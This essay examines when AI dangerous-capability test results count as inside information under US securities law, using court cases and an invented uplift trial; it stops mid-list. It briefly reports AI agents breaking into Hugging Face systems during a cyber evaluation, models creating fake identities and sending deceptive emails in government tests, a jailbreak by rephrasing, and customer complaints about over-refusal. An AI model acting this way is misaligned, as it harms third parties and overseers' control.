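# Dangerous capability evaluation results as material nonpublic information

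## What a capability test result is, and the securities rules it can meet

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into a company's network. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models, run these tests before releasing a model and often during training. They usually publish the results later in a system card, a report that accompanies the model and describes its abilities and safety testing.

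In the meantime, a small group of people knows something that the investing public does not. US securities law calls such knowledge material nonpublic information (MNPI), or inside information, if it is substantially likely to matter to a reasonable investor's decision. The rules on MNPI developed around mergers, earnings and mineral discoveries. They are now relevant to AI safety testing too, because most of the leading American developers are publicly traded or belong to a company that is.

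### Three kinds of test

What a developer tests for depends largely on its own safety policy. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of twelve companies. Nine of the policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the policy calls for stronger safeguards or a delay. The most common concerns are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

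An uplift trial measures how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than without it. Testers recruit people of a certain skill level, give one group the model and the other only ordinary tools, and compare how many succeed. The result depends on which people and tools they choose. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology, for example, concerns meaningful help to novices relative to the tools available in 2021, so a model could cross it while adding little to what other AI systems already offer. Anthropic's policy, in the version that METR compared, had one threshold for people with roughly an undergraduate science degree and a higher one for state weapons programmes with moderate resources. A trial on novices provides little evidence about state programmes. These trials are also slow, so developers run quicker tests alongside them. For its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model, Anthropic combined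 uplift trials on novices with tests of how well the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and with a public set of biology questions.

An autonomy evaluation tests how long or complex a task a model can complete without human help. The model works as an agent, with a computer and a set of tools, on tasks that skilled people have also been timed doing. Testers often summarise the outcome as a time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. Some safety policies address the danger that a model could copy itself across servers and earn money to keep running. More of them address the danger that models will speed up AI development by doing expert research. But customers also pay for autonomy, such as the ability to finish a day's programming unaided, so a single score can both raise safety concerns and improve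 sales prospects.

Cyber evaluations include puzzles that involve recovering a hidden string of text, searches for unknown flaws in real software, and attacks on a simulated company network. A successful run can expose a weakness in someone else's product, so the result may be relevant to the value of shares in a company that had no part in the test.

### From raw runs to a system card

The "result" of an evaluation can mean any of five things, which differ in how much an investor would learn from them.

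A capability test first produces transcripts, logs and trial participants' worksheets. The evaluation staff see these, as do any contractors who grade them. Participants in an uplift trial know whether they succeeded but not how the groups compared. Grading then produces a score, which depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out the model's best performance, because too little effort makes a capable model look weak. Seven of the twelve policies in METR's comparison included a commitment on elicitation.

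Next, a committee or an executive compares the score with the capability threshold. This usually takes judgment, because most thresholds depend on words such as "meaningful" and "significantly", and two honest committees could reach different decisions from the same score. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded twelve companies' policies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept.

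The release decision is a further step. Under OpenAI's policy, a model that reaches the "High" threshold is not released until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk, and one that reaches the "Critical" threshold needs safeguards even during development. Meta's policy calls for halting development if the company cannot mitigate a critical risk. But Stelling and colleagues found that phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" qualified even major actions such as a pause, and that it was often unclear who would make the final decision. Someone who learns that a model has crossed a threshold therefore does not yet know whether its release will be delayed, which may be what an investor would pay to know.

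The system card comes last, and the model it accompanies may differ a little from the one the staff tested. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, one developer said it had run its evaluations on an earlier checkpoint (a saved version of a model in training) and then confirmed the automated results on the final one. An uplift trial with dozens of participants is much harder to repeat just before release.

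Outside evaluators can also learn of a result before then, and can end up knowing nearly as much as the company's staff. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, whose signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI according to METR, calls for independent outside evaluators unless the model has already been proven comparably safe or the developer cannot find evaluators after reasonable efforts. According to the Future of Life Institute's (2025) summary, the developer must give these evaluators information such as past evaluation results and adequate access, which can include the model version with the fewest safeguards. The evaluators must follow strict confidentiality protocols.

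Government testers, such as those at the UK AI Security Institute, may also examine a model before release. Google DeepMind's policy, which the Future of Life Institute (2025) quotes, says the company "aims" to share relevant information with the authorities if a model reaches a threshold and poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety. "Material" here refers to the size of the danger, not its importance to investors. Customers with early access may never see a score, but they can learn much the same thing if their security teams watch the model find flaws in their own systems.

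### An invented example

In this invented case, a listed AI developer worth $400 billion runs an uplift trial on an unreleased model. Forty people without specialist training attempt a task that stands in for part of the work of making a biological weapon. Twelve of the 20 people with the model succeed, compared with 5 of the 20 without it. The days in the table are counted from the end of the trial.

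| Day | Event | Who knows the result by then |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The trial ends and staff compute the score | The evaluation team |
| 12 | The company makes its threshold decision | Senior managers and their advisers as well |
| 20 | The company briefs government testers in confidence | A few officials as well |
| 30 | Planned release of the model, with its system card | The public, if the release goes ahead and the card includes the result |
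| 45 | Quarterly report to investors | No new group, unless the result is still unpublished and the report includes it |

The success rate rises from 25% without the model to 60% with it, a gain of 35 percentage points. Because the groups are so small, the true effect could be much smaller or much larger. A standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6 to 64 points. By Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, chance alone would produce a gap at least this unlikely about 5.4% of the time if the model made no difference. That is just above the 5% threshold many scientists use for statistical significance. So on day 0 the evaluation team has a result that is alarming but uncertain. For shareholders, each 1% move in the share price adds or removes $4 billion of market value.

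### Which developers have public investors

Alphabet (the parent of Google DeepMind), Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all build frontier models and have traded on US exchanges for years. SpaceX joined them on the market in June 2026. It oversees xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, and reports its AI unit's results every quarter. According to ABC News' *SpaceX revenue soars 161% as AI business grows* (2026), that unit earned $431 million from operations in the three months to September, after an operating loss of $1.26 billion the quarter before. SpaceX also sells rocket launches and satellite internet, so a test result at xAI concerns only one part of a large company.

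At Anthropic a test result concerns the whole business, and the company is now publicly traded. It priced its initial public offering (IPO) at $83 a share on 18 November, the day the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, declared its registration statement effective (Anthropic, 2026). A registration statement is the filing a company makes before selling shares to the public. Trading began on Nasdaq the next day. The shares opened at $111.50, which for a time valued the company at more than $2 trillion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

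Dina (2026), in *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'*, reported that staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of Anthropic's listing, so the people closest to unpublished test results could also be sellers from the start. Amazon owned nearly 15% of Anthropic and Google about 14%, so a surprise at Anthropic can affect the value of two other listed companies.

OpenAI remains private, but in June 2026 it announced that it had confidentially filed a draft registration statement. Morningstar's *OpenAI joins the mega-AI lab IPO race, but timing is uncertain* explains that a confidential filing lets a company get the SEC's comments and revise its disclosures before investors see them. A listing can follow soon after the draft. Anthropic (2026) announced its own confidential draft on 1 June, less than six months before its shares began to trade. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI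 expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*, reported in early November that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thought the company would be ready to list in 2027.

Securities law applies to OpenAI even though it is private, because the main US antifraud rule covers sales of private shares as well as public ones. Kitson also reported that the company was working on a funding round of about $30 billion.

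### Four separate questions

US securities law has no special rule for AI tests, so general rules apply. The antifraud rule, Rule 10b-5, covers both insider trading and misleading statements, and it requires scienter, meaning intent to deceive or recklessness. Regulation FD bars a listed company from telling selected investors or analysts material news before it tells the public. Listed companies must also file quarterly and annual reports, and a Form 8-K soon after specified events. A company that sells new shares to the public faces a stricter standard for the accuracy of its registration statement.

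Applying these rules to a test result means asking whether the result is material, whether it is nonpublic, whether anyone may trade on it or pass it on, and whether the company must disclose it. Much of the confusion about inside information comes from treating an answer to one of these questions as an answer to the others.

Materiality depends on what would matter to a reasonable investor, so a frightening result is not automatically material. In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that AI disclosure rules should require companies to report consequences for their operations, customers or finances rather than an abstract level of AI capability. In the invented case, an investor might care less about the 12 successes than about whether the release will still happen on day 30.

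Skadden's *When AI Models Access Nonpublic Information* (2026), a law firm's guide to the MNPI rules, describes information as nonpublic if it has not reached the market broadly. By that standard, the result is still nonpublic after the day 20 briefing of government testers.

Insider trading liability also depends on a duty. An employee owes the company's shareholders a duty not to trade on its confidential information. An outside evaluator usually has no direct duty to them, but may have promised the developer confidentiality, and trading in breach of that promise is misappropriation. The prohibition can also cover a tippee, someone who receives the information from a person with such a duty. Skadden notes that some courts require proof that the trader used the information, while others require only knowing possession at the time of the trade, the standard the SEC prefers.

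In the United States, a company does not have to publish MNPI merely because it possesses it. The classic case concerned a drilling result. In 1963 the mining company Texas Gulf Sulphur drilled a hole in Ontario that struck very rich ore, and it kept quiet for months while it bought the surrounding land. Several insiders bought shares in the meantime. In *SEC v. Texas Gulf Sulphur* (1968), a federal appeals court held that insiders had to disclose such a find or abstain from trading, but it accepted the company's own silence because the delay served a legitimate business purpose. The Supreme Court confirmed the general point in *Chiarella v. United States* (1980), holding that mere possession of nonpublic market information does not create a duty to disclose it.

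In the United States, a company must disclose a material test result only if something besides its materiality creates a duty to do so: an item in a required report, an earlier statement that would mislead without the result, a selective disclosure that triggers Regulation FD, or the company's wish to buy or sell its own shares. European Union law comes closer to a general duty to disclose. Under the Market Abuse Regulation, an issuer must publish inside information that directly concerns it as soon as possible, unless it meets the conditions for delay.

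A developer can also have a duty to publish information whether or not investors would care about it. California's SB 53, an AI safety law, requires large frontier developers to publish the framework they use to assess catastrophic risk.

Suppose the result in the invented case is material on day 0. An engineer on the evaluation team may not sell shares that day or tip off a friend who would. The company may lawfully stay silent that day if it is not trading in its own shares and has said nothing that the result makes misleading.

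## When a test result is material to investors

The ban on the engineer's sale depends on the assumption that the result was material on day 0. A court would test that assumption against the definition of materiality that the Supreme Court wrote for a shareholder vote in 1976 and later extended to Rule 10b-5. The definition sets no numerical threshold, and the closest precedents concern merger talks, a drill core and a cold remedy.

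### The legal test

To be material, a fact must be substantially likely to seem important to a reasonable shareholder. The Supreme Court set this standard in *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). TSC's shareholders were voting on a sale of their company to National Industries, which already owned 34% of it. The document they received before the vote disclosed that stake and said that five of TSC's ten directors were National's nominees, but it omitted that one of those nominees chaired the board and another chaired its executive committee. An appeals court had counted as material any fact that a reasonable shareholder "might" consider important. The Supreme Court thought that standard was too low, because managers who feared lawsuits would give shareholders too much trivial information.

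A fact can be material even if it would not have changed the shareholder's decision, as long as a reasonable investor would have seen it as significantly altering the "total mix" of available information. Since TSC's shareholders could already see National's influence, the Court would not rule that the omitted titles were material as a matter of law. For an AI developer, the total mix includes earlier system cards, public benchmark scores and what rivals have released. A cyber score slightly above the previous model's may add almost nothing to that mix.

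The Court also left most of these decisions to juries, saying a judge should decide alone only when reasonable minds could not differ. A company's lawyers therefore have to predict, often within days, what a jury might conclude years later.

In *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court considered when events that may never happen are material. Basic denied three times in 1977 and 1978 that it was in merger talks. In December 1978 its board accepted an offer of $46 a share, and shareholders who had sold in the meantime sued. Basic argued that merger talks become material only once the two sides agree on price and structure. One argument for this rule was that investors might read too much into talks that could still collapse. The Court rejected that argument, quoting a lower court's complaint that it "assumes that investors are nitwits".

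Under *Basic*, the materiality of an uncertain event depends on its probability and its magnitude for the company. The Court endorsed no formula for combining the two and quoted an advisory committee's view that none was possible. To judge the probability of a merger, it looked for signs of interest at the top of the company, such as board resolutions and instructions to investment bankers. Comparable signs at an AI developer would be a threshold decision, an order to pause training or a postponed launch. The Court confined its ruling to merger talks and expressly left aside other speculative information, such as earnings forecasts, though it had taken the balancing rule from a case about a physical test.

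### The Texas Gulf Sulphur drill core

The Second Circuit's *SEC v. Texas Gulf Sulphur Co.* (1968) concerned an ore discovery in Ontario. It is the closest precedent for capability testing because the inside information was an unpublished early result that could have led to a fortune or to nothing.

An aerial survey had found places where the rock conducted electricity unusually well. On 12 November 1963 the company finished its first hole at the most conductive part of one of them. Its chief geologist estimated by eye that 599 feet of the 655-foot core averaged 1.15% copper and 8.64% zinc. The president told the exploration group to keep the result secret, even from the company's other officers and directors. The crew hid the hole and deliberately drilled a barren core away from the ore. In December a chemical assay confirmed the estimate and also found silver. The company's own expert witnesses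 had never seen or heard of a comparable first hole in this kind of deposit.

Drilling then stopped until 31 March 1964 while the company bought land. During those months, several insiders and people they had allegedly tipped increased their holdings from 1,135 shares to 8,235. They also acquired 12,300 call options, which give the right to buy shares at a fixed price and pay off only if the shares rise.

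Rumours reached the New York newspapers on 11 April. The next day the company issued a press release saying that the drilling so far was inconclusive. On 16 April it announced a strike of at least 25 million tons. The shares had closed at $17.38 on the day drilling began and at $29.38 on 15 April. On the 16th they closed at $36.38, up 24% from the day before, and a month later they were at $58.25.

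The trial judge decided that the first core was not material. The defence's experts had all testified that a single hole could not establish a deposit worth mining, and the judge considered the result too remote to matter until 9 April, when further holes had given real evidence of mineable ore. The appeals court accepted the facts but applied a different standard. One core could not prove that there was a mine, but it made a very large mine more than a marginal possibility, and a reasonable investor would have wanted to know that. Speculators counted as reasonable investors. The visual estimate was material even before the assay, although it was less accurate. The court sent back to the trial judge the question of whether the press release had misled investors.

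The judges gave great weight to the insiders' own purchases, some by people who had never before owned the company's shares, and called them the only truly objective evidence that the core was material. In *Basic* the Supreme Court agreed that insider trades can indicate materiality, but it refused to set a lower standard for cases in which insiders had traded. An employee of an AI company who sold shares the morning after an alarming result would therefore be creating evidence that the result was material.

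The visual estimate resembles the quick automated tests that developers run alongside a slow uplift trial, and the assay resembles the trial itself. By that analogy, a preliminary score can be material before anyone has confirmed it. But the analogy is weaker for judging the size of the effect on the shares, because ore has a market price and a dangerous capability does not. The SEC's experts could value the ore found by 10 April at $26 to $29 a ton before costs. A capability's effect on the shares depends on what the company, its customers and the government do next, and may be positive or negative.

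### Results that are not statistically significant

The invented uplift trial had a p value of about 0.054, narrowly missing the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, so the developer might argue that it has not found anything yet. The maker of Zicam, a cold remedy, made a similar argument to the Supreme Court in *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano* (2011). Zicam accounted for about 70% of the company's sales. According to the shareholders who sued, doctors had been warning the company since 1999 about patients who lost their sense of smell after using it, and one doctor had seen ten such patients by September 2003. The company told investors in October that it was "poised for growth", and in January it raised its revenue forecast. On 30 January 2004, a newswire reported that the US drug regulator was looking into complaints. The shares fell from $13.55 to $11.97, almost 12%.

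The company argued that reports of harm were immaterial unless they were numerous enough to be statistically significant. The Court unanimously disagreed. The law firm Cooley's summary, *Supreme Court Rejects Bright Line Test for Materiality*, quotes the Court's central reasoning that doctors and regulators act on evidence of causation that is not statistically significant, so reasonable investors would sometimes do so too. The Court decided only whether the lawsuit could go ahead, taking the shareholders' allegations as true.

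The reasoning suits AI testing because developers also act before they are sure. In August 2026, OpenAI took costly precautions with a model called Astra because it could not rule out a critical cyber capability. It concluded that Astra had the capability only in September.

The *Basic* rule also concerns a different probability from the p value, namely the chance of an event that would affect the company, such as a postponed release. Such an event could be likely after a weak result if the safety committee is cautious, and unlikely after a strong one if good safeguards are ready.

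Noise still lowers the value of a result to investors. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company was concerned that the model may have seen the answers in its training data, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on that test than its predecessor, so contamination did not fully explain the first score. But someone who knew only about the 100% would have had good reason to discount it.

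### How a result becomes money

A test result affects a company's value most directly when it delays a release. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that after several days of internal tests, the company could not rule out that Astra met its "Critical" cyber threshold. OpenAI had reached that conclusion the night before. A model meets the threshold if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. In Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official said the company had told the administration that it planned to delay the release.

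On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described some of the effects on the company's work. OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. New monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed for the monitored work. Not all of this was due to the test result, since the two-week pause followed an incident in which OpenAI's agents, while running a cyber evaluation, broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, another AI company.

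By 1 September OpenAI had decided that Astra did meet the threshold, and that its safeguards were good enough to release it. OpenAI said the model was coming soon but would not give a date, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI was private, so there was no public share price from which to judge how investors viewed the delay.

A result can also reduce a model's revenue after release, because the stronger safeguards it prompts interrupt legitimate customers. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might pause or stop ordinary work, including tasks unrelated to security. Customers had already complained about how often Anthropic's models refused requests. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* reported that Anthropic's updated models would intervene in 85% fewer medical or biology questions.

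Government action can lead a company to withdraw a product that is already on sale. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic took its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline after the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using them. It restored them on 1 July. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) describes media reports about the cause. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, had reportedly got Fable to reveal software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question, and had taken the finding to the White House. Anthropic called the vulnerabilities minor and said rival models could find the same ones. Dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the ability a normal feature of any model built to write secure code.

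If Anthropic and the executives were right, the company lost its top products for 19 days because of a technically modest finding, while it was valued at nearly $1 trillion and preparing to go public. To estimate how such a finding would affect investors, an evaluation team would have to predict how officials would react, and the score would be little help in predicting that.

Liability usually takes longer to arise, because someone has to suffer harm first. By February 2004, nine people had sued the maker of Zicam over their lost sense of smell. If someone used an AI model in an attack, the victims' lawyers could cite an earlier test result as evidence that the developer knew of the danger. The chance of such a lawsuit may be small for any one model, but the damages could be enormous.

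The same kind of result can also make a company more valuable. In April 2026 Anthropic judged its Claude Mythos model too risky for general release and offered a preview to around 40 organisations for defensive security work through Project Glasswing. Nolan (2026), in *What Anthropic's too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*, thought the decision could help Anthropic commercially because it advertised a lead over competitors and brought the company closer to large corporate customers. Early estimates suggested that Anthropic could charge participants about five times as much as for its previous top model. But a researcher at a security startup told Nolan that Anthropic probably also lacked the computing power to serve Mythos widely. Someone who heard only that a release was on hold could easily misjudge the reason and might bet on the shares moving in the wrong direction.

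### Putting numbers on the invented trial

Suppose that on day 0 a well-informed investor would see a 40% chance of a delay costing $5 billion and a 5% chance of a forced withdrawal costing $60 billion. The expected loss is then:

0.40 × $5 billion + 0.05 × $60 billion = $2 billion + $3 billion = $5 billion

That amount is 1.25% of the company's $400 billion market value, and more than half of it comes from the event that will probably not happen. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

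| Change to the example | Expected loss | Share of market value |
|---|---|---|
| No change | $5.0 billion | 1.25% |
| Chance of withdrawal is 1% | $2.6 billion | 0.65% |
| Chance of withdrawal is 10% | $8.0 billion | 2.00% |
| Chance of delay rises to 90% after the day 12 decision | $7.5 billion | 1.88% |
| A delay costs only $1 billion | $3.4 billion | 0.85% |
| The developer belongs to a group worth $4 trillion | $5.0 billion | 0.13% |

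The chance of a withdrawal is the hardest input to estimate because there is so little history to go on. Two sensible people could put it at 1% and 10%, and the second would calculate an expected loss three times as large. The last row shows why a result at a developer inside a very large group may not be material to the group's shareholders, even if it would be material to the developer's shareholders if it were a separate company.

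Investors will also have expected some trouble before the trial began. If the share price already reflected a 15% chance of delay and a 1% chance of withdrawal, it included $1.35 billion of the expected loss. The result then adds $3.65 billion to the expected loss, or 0.91% of market value.

The same result may also contain good news. If there is a 30% chance that it reveals a commercial lead worth $15 billion, the expected gain of $4.5 billion nearly cancels the original $5 billion loss. The result still matters because large gains and large losses have both become more likely, and an investor deciding how many shares to hold would want to know that.

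There is no settled answer on whether 1.25% is enough. The developer could point out that technology shares often move that much on days without important news. The SEC could reply that the figure includes a one-in-twenty chance of losing 15% of the company's value, which few investors would ignore. On these numbers, materiality is arguable on day 0. The case for it becomes much stronger on day 12 if the company decides the model has crossed a threshold and postpones the release.

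### When other companies' shares move more

Most market evidence on capability news comes from companies that did not build the models. Anthropic's shares began trading only in November 2026, but investors had been selling shares in security companies all year in response to its announcements.

Those shares fell in February 2026 after Anthropic launched Claude Code Security, a tool that looks for vulnerabilities in code and helps fix them. Because this was a product launch, investors may have been responding more to a new competitor than to any new ability.

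Cybersecurity shares fell again on 27 March (Sharecast News, 2026), the day after Fortune reported that Anthropic had accidentally left draft documents about Mythos open to the public through its website's publishing system. They also fell in April, after Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on the 7th and said that AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. CRN's *Software, Cybersecurity Stocks Drop Despite Anthropic AI Collaboration* gives the closing prices for 9 April.

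| Company | 27 March, during trading | 9 April, at the close |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | −5.4% | −7.5% |
| Palo Alto Networks | −5.5% | −3.9% |
| Zscaler | −5.6% | −11.4% |

Shares in Tenable, which sells vulnerability management tools, were down 8.3% on 27 March. Analysts at the bank Berenberg called the wider sell-off harsh. They said that the functions under discussion were not new in principle and that securing code as programmers write it made up only about 1.2% of the cybersecurity market, but they accepted that the news was not positive for Tenable and similar companies. The leaked drafts also described a larger and more expensive class of model, so investors were not reacting to a cyber test alone.

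The April figures are hard to interpret for other reasons. The wider market rose on 9 April, so a general fall cannot explain them. But Anthropic had made its announcement two days earlier, and investors usually respond to important news faster than that. Snowflake and ServiceNow, which mainly sell software other than security products, fell by 11.8% and 7.9%, which suggests that investors were worried about AI's effect on software companies in general. Analysts had also recently disagreed about whether AI would help or hurt Zscaler. Shares in CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks fell even though both companies were partners in Project Glasswing.

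Together, these episodes make it plausible that news of a large advance in cyber capability can lower a security company's value by several per cent, though none of them isolates the effect of a single test result.

The same news may be minor for the developer. Suppose an unpublished cyber result would add $4 billion to the invented developer's value and cut the value of a $10 billion security company by 8%, or $0.8 billion. The developer's gain is five times the security company's loss, but only 1% of the developer's value. Courts weigh an event against the company's activity as a whole, so the result could be immaterial to the developer's shareholders and material to the security company's. Whether someone who knows the result may trade in the security company's shares depends on the duties that person owes.

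### Results that seem too technical or too common

A test result can be material even if few investors understand it. A developer might argue that a reasonable investor would ignore a model's escape from a browser's sandbox, the barrier that keeps a web page away from the rest of the computer, because few investors could say what it means. Few investors in 1963 could have judged a core with 8.64% zinc either, but a broker who specialised in mining shares could, and testified that 200 feet of core would already have been very significant. The Second Circuit held that insiders who want to trade must first disclose the basic facts but may keep their educated guesses to themselves. Outsiders can then apply their own expertise. Specialists may still get it wrong, as Berenberg thought the market had in March, but an investor would want to know about a fact that is likely to move the price.

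The argument that such results are too common to be material is stronger. *'Matrixx,' Materiality and Statistical Significance* (Summers and Newman, 2016) points out that drug companies receive hundreds of thousands of reports of side effects each year. The Supreme Court did not want every report to count as material, so it required "something more" than a report's existence, which could come from the report's source, content and context. Summers and Newman found this guidance disappointingly unclear.

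AI developers run tests throughout training, and most scores are close to what staff expected. Those scores are usually immaterial, and publishing all of them would produce the flood of trivial information that worried the Court in *TSC*. A result is more likely to be material if it comes from a careful trial rather than a single informal attempt, if it crosses a threshold in the company's safety policy, and if it concerns a model that generates much of the company's revenue. Similarly, a handful of reports about Zicam were important because the product made up so much of its maker's sales.

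### Catastrophic risks that investors cannot avoid

Courts usually measure materiality by the value of the shares, so a finding that would alarm governments could look too small to matter to an investor. Suppose the invented trial implied a 0.1% chance that the model would contribute to a disaster that caused $10 trillion of damage and destroyed the company. The expected damage to the world would be $10 billion. But shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth, because limited liability protects their other property. Their expected loss would be 0.1% of the shares' $400 billion value, or $0.4 billion.

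The share price might not fall by that much. An investor who feared a disaster big enough to ruin most companies could sell the developer's shares, but would have nothing safe to buy with the money. Selling makes sense only if the shares are likely to do worse than the alternatives. Investors have some protection against smaller disasters. For instance, someone who expected a pandemic could sell airline shares.

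One can still argue that a finding of this kind is material. In *Texas Gulf Sulphur*, the Second Circuit's definition of material facts included those that may affect investors' desire to buy, sell or hold shares, and some people would not want to own a company that was taking such a risk. A court might answer that this is a moral preference and not a reasonable investor's financial judgment. The argument is stronger when shareholders are voting, as they were in *TSC*, because electing different directors might prevent a disaster, while selling shares would not.

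A finding that a model could cause a catastrophe is most likely to be material because of how people would respond to it. The company may postpone the model, officials may restrict it, and customers may leave, all long before any disaster. Such a finding is least likely to be material when neither the company nor any government is expected to act on it.

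## When a result counts as public, and who may be told first

A material result stops being inside information once investors generally have it. Until then, a developer may tell some outsiders and not others. The main US limit on that choice is Regulation FD ("fair disclosure"), which the SEC adopted in 2000 because companies were warning favoured analysts and investors about news such as poor earnings before telling everyone else. Compared with most companies, AI developers have more outsiders to brief, including contractors, government testers, cloud providers and large customers.

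### What makes a result public

The SEC's *Selective Disclosure and Insider Trading* (2000), which adopted Regulation FD, took its definition of "nonpublic" from earlier cases. Information is nonpublic unless someone has distributed it in a way that makes it available to investors generally. Under a 1973 SEC decision about the cosmetics company Faberge, the news must go out through channels that the market recognises, and investors must also have a reasonable period to react to it.

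Texas Gulf Sulphur began reading reporters its announcement of an ore strike at 10 a.m. on 16 April 1964. One of its directors phoned a broker shortly before 10:20 and ordered shares. The news did not appear on the Dow Jones wire, then the main source of market news, until 10:54. The Second Circuit held that the director should have waited at least until the news could be expected to appear there. The court also thought that insiders might have to wait longer when the news is hard to translate into an investment decision.

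There is no fixed waiting period before a disclosed result counts as public. The SEC's guidance on company websites, published in the Federal Register (2008), cites one court that allowed two days for the market to absorb unexpected news and another that refused to presume an immediate reaction. A test result probably needs more time than an earnings figure. Traders can compare earnings with analysts' forecasts in seconds, but they have no published forecast of how many novices will succeed in an uplift trial. The delayed fall in cybersecurity shares after the Mythos announcement may be an example.

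### System cards posted online

Developers usually publish test results on their own websites. According to the Federal Register guidance, whether this makes the results public depends on whether investors know to look there, whether the company regularly posts important news on the site, how prominently it displays the information and whether the media pick it up. The guidance applies to Regulation FD and expressly leaves open when information is public for insider trading purposes, but the two questions are similar.

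A system card from a large developer should do well on most of these factors, because reporters and analysts start reading it within hours. Its location may count against it, since investors may follow the company's investor relations page and ignore its research blog. The SEC treats a company blog like any other part of the website, so a developer could address this by stating in its quarterly reports that it posts safety results on its blog.

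A company can satisfy a duty to disclose an evaluation result as soon as it posts the result online. But an executive who discusses that result privately a few minutes later may still be passing on nonpublic information, because investors have not had time to react.

Suppose the developer in the invented case publishes a 200-page system card. The summary mentions "improved performance on biology tasks", and the 12 successes out of 20 appear only on page 140. An analyst who finds the number may use it, because the SEC did not want to discourage analysts from working out the significance of information that others overlook. The developer is in a weaker position, because under the buried facts doctrine a court can treat a disclosure as misleading if it hides material information in a footnote or an appendix. If an executive directs a favoured investor to page 140 in the first hour after publication,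 the SEC could also argue that the number was not yet public in any practical sense. That argument becomes weaker within days, as specialists write about the card. It may weaken faster now that investors can have a language model search the whole document in seconds, but no court has said how much difference that makes.

Some material stays nonpublic even after the developer publishes something about it. When Anthropic announced Mythos, it had found many unfixed software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the company published cryptographic hashes of the details. A hash is a short string computed from a text. People can use it to check later that the text has not changed, but they cannot work out the text from it. Investors could therefore see that Anthropic was holding back specific findings without learning which products had the flaws.

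### Social media, leaks and outside reports

A company may also release material news on social media if investors know it will do so, as KMK Law's *Regulation Fair Disclosure* explains. The SEC took this position after investigating Netflix, whose chief executive had announced on a personal Facebook page that customers had watched more than a billion hours of video in a month. An AI researcher who posts a test score on a personal account has probably not made it public in this sense. News coverage of the post might make the score public, but the company cannot count on that.

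Leaks are harder to classify. Anthropic's exposed drafts about Mythos were accessible but not public, because hardly anyone knew about them before Fortune reported on them. A news report can make the facts it contains public once investors have had time to react. Anything the reporter left out remains nonpublic, and the company's knowledge of whether the story is true may also remain nonpublic. For example, newspaper rumours about Texas Gulf Sulphur left investors unsure of the size of its discovery.

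An outside evaluator can also make a result public. The UK AI Security Institute reported that two models had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its cyber tests in July 2026. For example, they created fake GitHub identities and sent deceptive emails. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) attributed 17 of the actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the other two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Once the financial press has covered a report like this, its contents are public even if the developer never comments. If a small evaluator posts a result on a website that few investors read, the result could remain nonpublic for some time.

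### How Regulation FD works

When a company covered by Regulation FD discloses material nonpublic information about itself or its securities to certain kinds of outsiders, it must also disclose that information to the public.

The SEC's *Regulation FD* (2000) covers companies that have securities registered for public trading or that must file regular reports with the SEC. It applies to Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX, and to Anthropic now that it is listed. OpenAI is private, so Regulation FD does not stop it from telling one investor about a test result and not another. Foreign private issuers, which include many overseas companies with US listings, are also exempt.

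Regulation FD covers only information about the company that discloses it, so the rule does not require a developer to publish a software flaw that matters only to another company's shareholders.

Regulation FD covers disclosures by directors, executive officers, investor relations and public relations staff, and anyone else at the company who regularly talks to investors or market professionals. An engineer who tells a friend at a hedge fund about a test is normally outside the rule, because someone who breaches a duty to the company is not speaking for it. The engineer may still be guilty of illegal tipping. But the company cannot avoid the rule by having an engineer pass on a message from the chief executive.

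**The listener.** The current text, in eCFR's *General rule regarding selective disclosure*, lists four groups:

- brokers, dealers and people associated with them
- investment advisers, large institutional managers and their associates
- investment funds, including hedge funds, and their affiliates
- holders of the company's securities, if it is reasonably foreseeable that they will trade on the information

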